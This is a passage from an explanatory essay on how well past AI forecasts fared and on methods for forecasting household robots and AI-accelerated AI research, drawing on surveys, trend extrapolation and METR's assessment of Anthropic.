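| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer screen (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Computer security contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
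| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a good record on the tests, much better than that of Steinhardt's forecasters on MATH. But it covers only one year, and the respondents followed AI closely. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which made them far more optimistic than most of the researchers Grace surveyed. They still underestimated revenue by almost half.

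More dramatic forecasts were less accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in spring 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The largest miss was on a test of fixing software faults, where the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85% and the best model got 74.5%. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew about as fast as predicted.

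Early results for 2026 suggest that forecasters were too cautious again, at least about software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring the panel had raised its forecasts of AI's impact compared with nine months earlier.

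The State of AI Report, an annual review, has made and graded year-ahead predictions since 2018. By its 2026 edition it had counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were full hits. That rate is hard to interpret because the same people choose and grade the predictions, and a forecaster can get nearly everything right by making only safe predictions.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published ten predictions about what AI would probably be unable to do by the end of the year. One was that AI would not be able to play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training or much help. In August, she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this prediction had already failed. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50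 hours.

Cotra had also forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks. The best measured horizon in January was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Her median forecast was 24 hours. A month or so later, after a model reached about 12 hours, she wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". METR's current tasks can't reliably measure a horizon as long as 24 hours, so it may be impossible to tell at the end of the year how far off she was.

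## How can the history of slow research inform a forecast?

Forecasters could predict test scores for the end of 2025 because the tests already existed and the scores were rising. A general household robot, meaning one that can do most chores in a home it has never seen, has no agreed test and could be a few years or many decades away. Forecasters can estimate when such a technology will arrive in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail. They can look up how long similar problems took, ask experts how far their field has come, rank tasks by expected difficulty, or extend a measured trend.

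### How long did similar problems take?

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. Using one is a common remedy for the planning fallacy because it works even if nobody can list the remaining steps. It assumes that the new case resembles the old ones.

Programs could name the objects in photographs 46 years after Papert's memo. Language models could handle Bar-Hillel's box and pen about 60 years after his paper, and the public could ride in driverless taxis 33 years after Dickmanns's van drove itself along the Autobahn. The average is 46 years. But Ernst connected a mechanical hand to a computer in 1961, and 65 years later robots still can't handle whatever they find in a home. That problem has already taken longer than any of the other three. An average of solved problems makes research look faster than it is, because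 it leaves out the problems that are still open.

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, tried to be more systematic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears how many people work on AI, how much computing they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what chance such a person should give AGI by the end of 2036. A summary by his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists the four reference classes he used:

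| Reference class | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1% | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | At most 9% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies now in development | At most 9% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | Least |

The second class has only two clear members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The third sets an upper limit on the estimate. Many fields have ambitious goals, so anyone who gives AGI a high chance just because it is such a goal has to expect far more breakthroughs than recent decades produced. Together the classes gave a 4% chance of AGI. Davidson raised this to 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%, mainly because the number of AI researchers and the computing they used were growing fast.

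He chose the classes and weights by judgement, as he says, and meant the result only as a starting point. Someone isolated since 1956 wouldn't know that AI can now write software and prove new theorems, and anyone who does know this should move a long way from 8%. Those theorems also weaken his fourth class, which measures how long conjectures went unresolved when only people were working on them.

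### Hanson's question

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson described asking people with twenty years' experience in a branch of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their branch had covered in that time. Hanson, a former AI researcher, guessed 5 to 10% for work on reasoning with probabilities, and colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. At a steady pace, a field that covers 5% in twenty years needs $20 / 0.05 = 400$ years for the whole distance, so 380 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

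He went on collecting answers until 2017. The last column below extends some of them at a steady pace.

| Expert | Field | Year of answer | Covered in 20 years | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
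| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Less than 1% | After 3990 |

The dates for language now look far too late. Hanson asked people to judge their field as they would have defined it twenty years earlier, so Cardie was measuring progress towards the field's 1993 goals. Language models now do most of the tasks in those goals, such as translating and summarising, about as well as people or better.

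The main mistake was to assume a steady pace. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in twenty years, and its pace doubles every decade. It covers 20% in the next twenty years and 80% in the twenty after that, so it arrives within 40 more years instead of 380. It was reasonable to expect faster progress, because the computing power a dollar buys was growing about 1.5-fold a year, or more than 3,000-fold in twenty years. If that growth produced the 5%, then continuing at the same pace for another 380 years would mean multiplying computing power by more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Reaching human level would not require that much if the brain estimates are even roughly right.

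*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by AI Impacts, compares the answers Hanson collected from experts with those of 107 machine-learning researchers who were asked a similar question in 2016. The experts' answers implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020, and the researchers' answers implied 36. Experience explains part of the difference. The answers of researchers with less than ten years in their field implied a wait of 24 years, while those of the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. AI Impacts points out that you would expect this if most of the progress was recent, since the veterans were also averaging over the slow decades.

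Percentages like these also depend on how people define the goal. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that researchers learn more about what human-level AI involves with each success, so the goal recedes almost as fast as they approach it. Hanson sensibly guarded against this by insisting on the old definition of each field.

His survey predicted the order in which fields would advance better than it predicted the timing. The language experts reported at least ten times as much progress as Dollar did in grasping, and machines mastered language long before they could reliably handle the objects in a kitchen drawer.

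### Ranking tasks and extending trends

Erdil's ranking of tasks by difficulty, which put mathematics before plumbing, has held up so far. Erdil recommends such comparisons especially for things that AI can't do at all yet, because there is no trend to extend. But a ranking gives no dates, so we can't use it to predict whether a household robot will follow research mathematics by two years or forty. It is also reliable only if whatever makes a task hard for machines now continues to do so. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted in 2013 that automation would depend on whether programmers could plan for every contingency. Generative AI overturned that prediction within about ten years.

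A forecaster can get a date from a measured trend if the trend continues and the forecaster knows what level it has to reach. Computing power grew steadily enough to extrapolate for decades, but that didn't settle how much computing, or what else, a human-level machine needs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 Moravec predicted such a machine for 2010, and in 1999 he predicted it for 2040.

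Trends can also change speed. METR first found that time horizons for software tasks doubled every 7 months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about 3.5 months. Growing the time horizon from 12 hours to a working month would take a little over two years at the first rate and about thirteen months at the second. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were warning that capabilities were "getting harder to measure". For household robots, there is hardly any trend to extrapolate, because Figure's success rate of 56% in thirty unfamiliar homes is a single result and nobody had run the same trial a year earlier.

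### A household robot after 65 years

Suppose we know only that people have worked on a general household robot for 65 years without success, and that 2026 is equally likely to fall anywhere between the first attempt and the eventual success. There is a 1 in 2 chance that it falls in the first half of that period, in which case the whole job will take more than twice 65 years. There is a 1 in 3 chance that it falls in the first third, and then the job will take more than three times as long. In general, the chance that the total will be more than $k$ times the time spent so far is $1/k$. Ten more years would make the total 75, so the chance of success by 2036 is

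$$1 - \frac{65}{75} \approx 0.13$$

or 13%. By the same rule, the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2091.

But calendar years may be the wrong measure, since far more people work on robots now than in 1961. If the rule applies to total research effort instead, the chance depends on how much that total grows. If the total doubles every five years, it will be four times as large in ten years, and the chance is $1 - 1/4 = 75\%$. If it doubles every two years, it will be 32 times as large in ten years, and the chance is 97%.

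| What the clock measures | Growth of the total in ten years | Chance of success by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.15 times | 13% |
| Effort growing 4% a year | 1.5 times | 32% |
| Effort growing 11% a year | 2.8 times | 65% |
| Effort doubling every five years | 4 times | 75% |
| Effort doubling every two years | 32 times | 97% |

The 4% is the typical growth rate of a research field, and the 11% is an estimate of growth in the number of AI researchers. Both figures come from Open Philanthropy's summary, and neither is specific to robotics.

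Every row uses the same history and the same rule, so the calculation shows how sensitive such arguments are to the choice of clock. It is not a forecast. The starting date matters just as much. Someone who thinks serious work began only with the success of deep learning in 2012 has 14 years of history instead of 65, and gets 42% using calendar time.

The 97% is especially hard to believe. If effort had doubled every two years since 1996, the rule would give only a 1 in 32,768 chance that nobody had built the robot by now. So either effort hasn't grown that fast for long, or doubling it achieves much less than the rule implies.

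Davidson objects to rules of this kind because they ignore things we know. If a new building has been standing for a month, nobody expects it to last just one more month, because buildings usually stand for years. He shows that a similar rule, Laplace's rule of succession, would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. His own method starts from a guess about how hard the problem looked beforehand, and his central guess for AGI was a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. With that guess, the calendar figure for the household robot drops from 13% to about 3%. His AGI estimates also depended on what was counted, though less strongly. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers and 15% counting computing power.

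### The case for multi-decade timelines

All of these durations come from a time when people did the research. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones from the outside. The best reason to think he is wrong is that AI now does some of the research.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) argued that this would not speed things up much for a long time. Erdil's median estimate was that remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home, would be fully automated in about twenty years, with a 30% chance within ten. Earlier, *AI Timelines* gave his median for a very similar question as 40 years, compared with Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Daniel Kokotajlo's 4.

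Erdil started by estimating that people doing remote work earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. He treated that as the revenue AI would bring in if it did all their jobs. He calculated that sales at the chip maker Nvidia would reach that level in seven or eight years if their growth continued. But he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s before the growth rate fell about tenfold.

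The revenue of the leading AI companies shows little sign of that slowdown so far. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts it at 3.2 times the previous year's in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Those figures leave out Google's Gemini and measure something different from Nvidia's sales. Internet companies also looked unstoppable until 2000, and a few months is a short time to judge by.

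Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much by improving software. He argued that research is messier than writing code, and that new ideas require computing power for experiments and data from the real world, which an AI researcher cannot produce by reasoning alone. Many of the best ideas also work only in very large training runs. He gave a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months within the decade while the supply of computing power no more than doubled. He did not expect a substantial acceleration of any kind until AI had automated much of the economy.

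### AI that speeds up AI research

That last expectation now looks doubtful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI had not automated much of the economy by the time of the assessment. A small METR team spent eleven weeks on it, during which they examined internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

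The main measurement in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

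The size of the speed-up is much less certain than the headline figure suggests. Other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's conclusion may therefore have more support than the published numbers provide, but outsiders can't check that.

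If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it has to speed up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Better models come from better methods and from more training computation. If the computation grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

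$$\text{pace of new methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{researchers' work} \times \text{experiment computing}}$$

If the computing power available for experiments stays the same, tripling the pace takes $3^2 = 9$ times as much work, and doubling it takes 4 times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now get about ten times as much done as they would without AI. Staff informally report getting about twelve times as much done.

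In a July 2026 note, METR guessed that researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. The note also gives two reasons to distrust reports of enormous gains. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same job, or it may mostly speed up low-value code that nobody would have written without it. Individual researchers are probably working much faster, but the tenfold figure is a guess that depends on several others.

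Cotra adds that if faster research keeps producing AI that speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The bottlenecks Erdil describes are the obvious reason this might not happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A year of research at double speed is strong evidence against Erdil's view that acceleration has to wait for the wider economy, but weak evidence about whether the pace will keep rising. Shortages of data and computing power for experiments might not slow research until it reaches five or ten times the old speed.

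### Does the speed-up reach physical experiments?

METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and the benchmarks behind it don't measure how well a robot makes a bed. Robotics researchers can use the same AI to write code, design experiments and analyse results, but they still have to wait while a robot folds a towel.

Suppose half the time in a robotics project goes on work at a computer and half on trials with robots, and AI makes the computer work ten times as fast. The whole project then goes

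$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. If trials take up 80% of the time, it goes only 1.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast computer work couldn't do better than 2 times in the first case and 1.25 times in the second.

Companies can avoid some of this delay by buying more robots. Under the statistical rule used for driverless cars, a company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that its robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials. At ten minutes each, those trials would take 500 hours with one robot or ten hours with fifty. Better simulations could reduce the number of trials, and Figure has found that video of people can replace some robot data. An AI that designs better ways of learning from video would improve robots without needing to operate one.

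Other physical work is harder to do in parallel. Engineers have to wear out a robot finger to learn whether it would survive a year of housework. They can speed up the test by running the finger day and night, but if it fails, they have to redesign it, get new parts and start again. The technology for recording touch that Brooks says is missing would also need to be built and tested. AI-accelerated research will therefore probably bring household robots sooner, but it will speed them up less than language models, at least until AI can also run the laboratories and factories. This is a reason not to count every extra hour of AI work as an hour of robotics research in the calculation for the household robot. The faster clocks are appropriate only if effort on hardware and data grows too.

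### Preparing instead of predicting

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argues that society should rely less on such forecasts and adapt to technologies that are clearly coming, instead of trying to guess the next breakthrough. Google, where Waymo began, was testing driverless cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago, and Narayanan says there was little reason to doubt that they would eventually work. Governments could have spent that time planning how to compensate drivers who stood to lose their jobs. Instead, he says, people noticed only when the cars were already on the road, and some policymakers now want to ban them.

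He also warns against taking comfort from the slow history of robotics. Computer vision was also a standard example of a hard problem until results suddenly improved around 2012. A similar breakthrough in robotics could come at any time, but he expects people to have years to respond, because even breakthrough technologies spread slowly. Electric power, for example, took about forty years to replace steam in factories.

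His advice is useful even to someone who thinks his predictions are wrong, since people could plan for driverless taxis without knowing when they would arrive. But the advice depends on slow adoption, and Gemini's rise to a billion users in three and a half years shows that software can spread much faster than electric motors did. It also requires people to agree on which technologies are clearly coming, which is itself a forecast. In 2021, few governments would have included machines that do research mathematics.

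It is fairly safe to assume that household robots will be adopted slowly. After someone builds a dependable one, companies would still have to manufacture millions of them with durable hands and persuade people to let them into their homes. If a government waited until a robot passed a demanding trial to start planning for the cleaners and care workers affected, it would probably still have several years to prepare. It might have no such warning about AI that speeds up AI research, because a developer can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside the company has used it.
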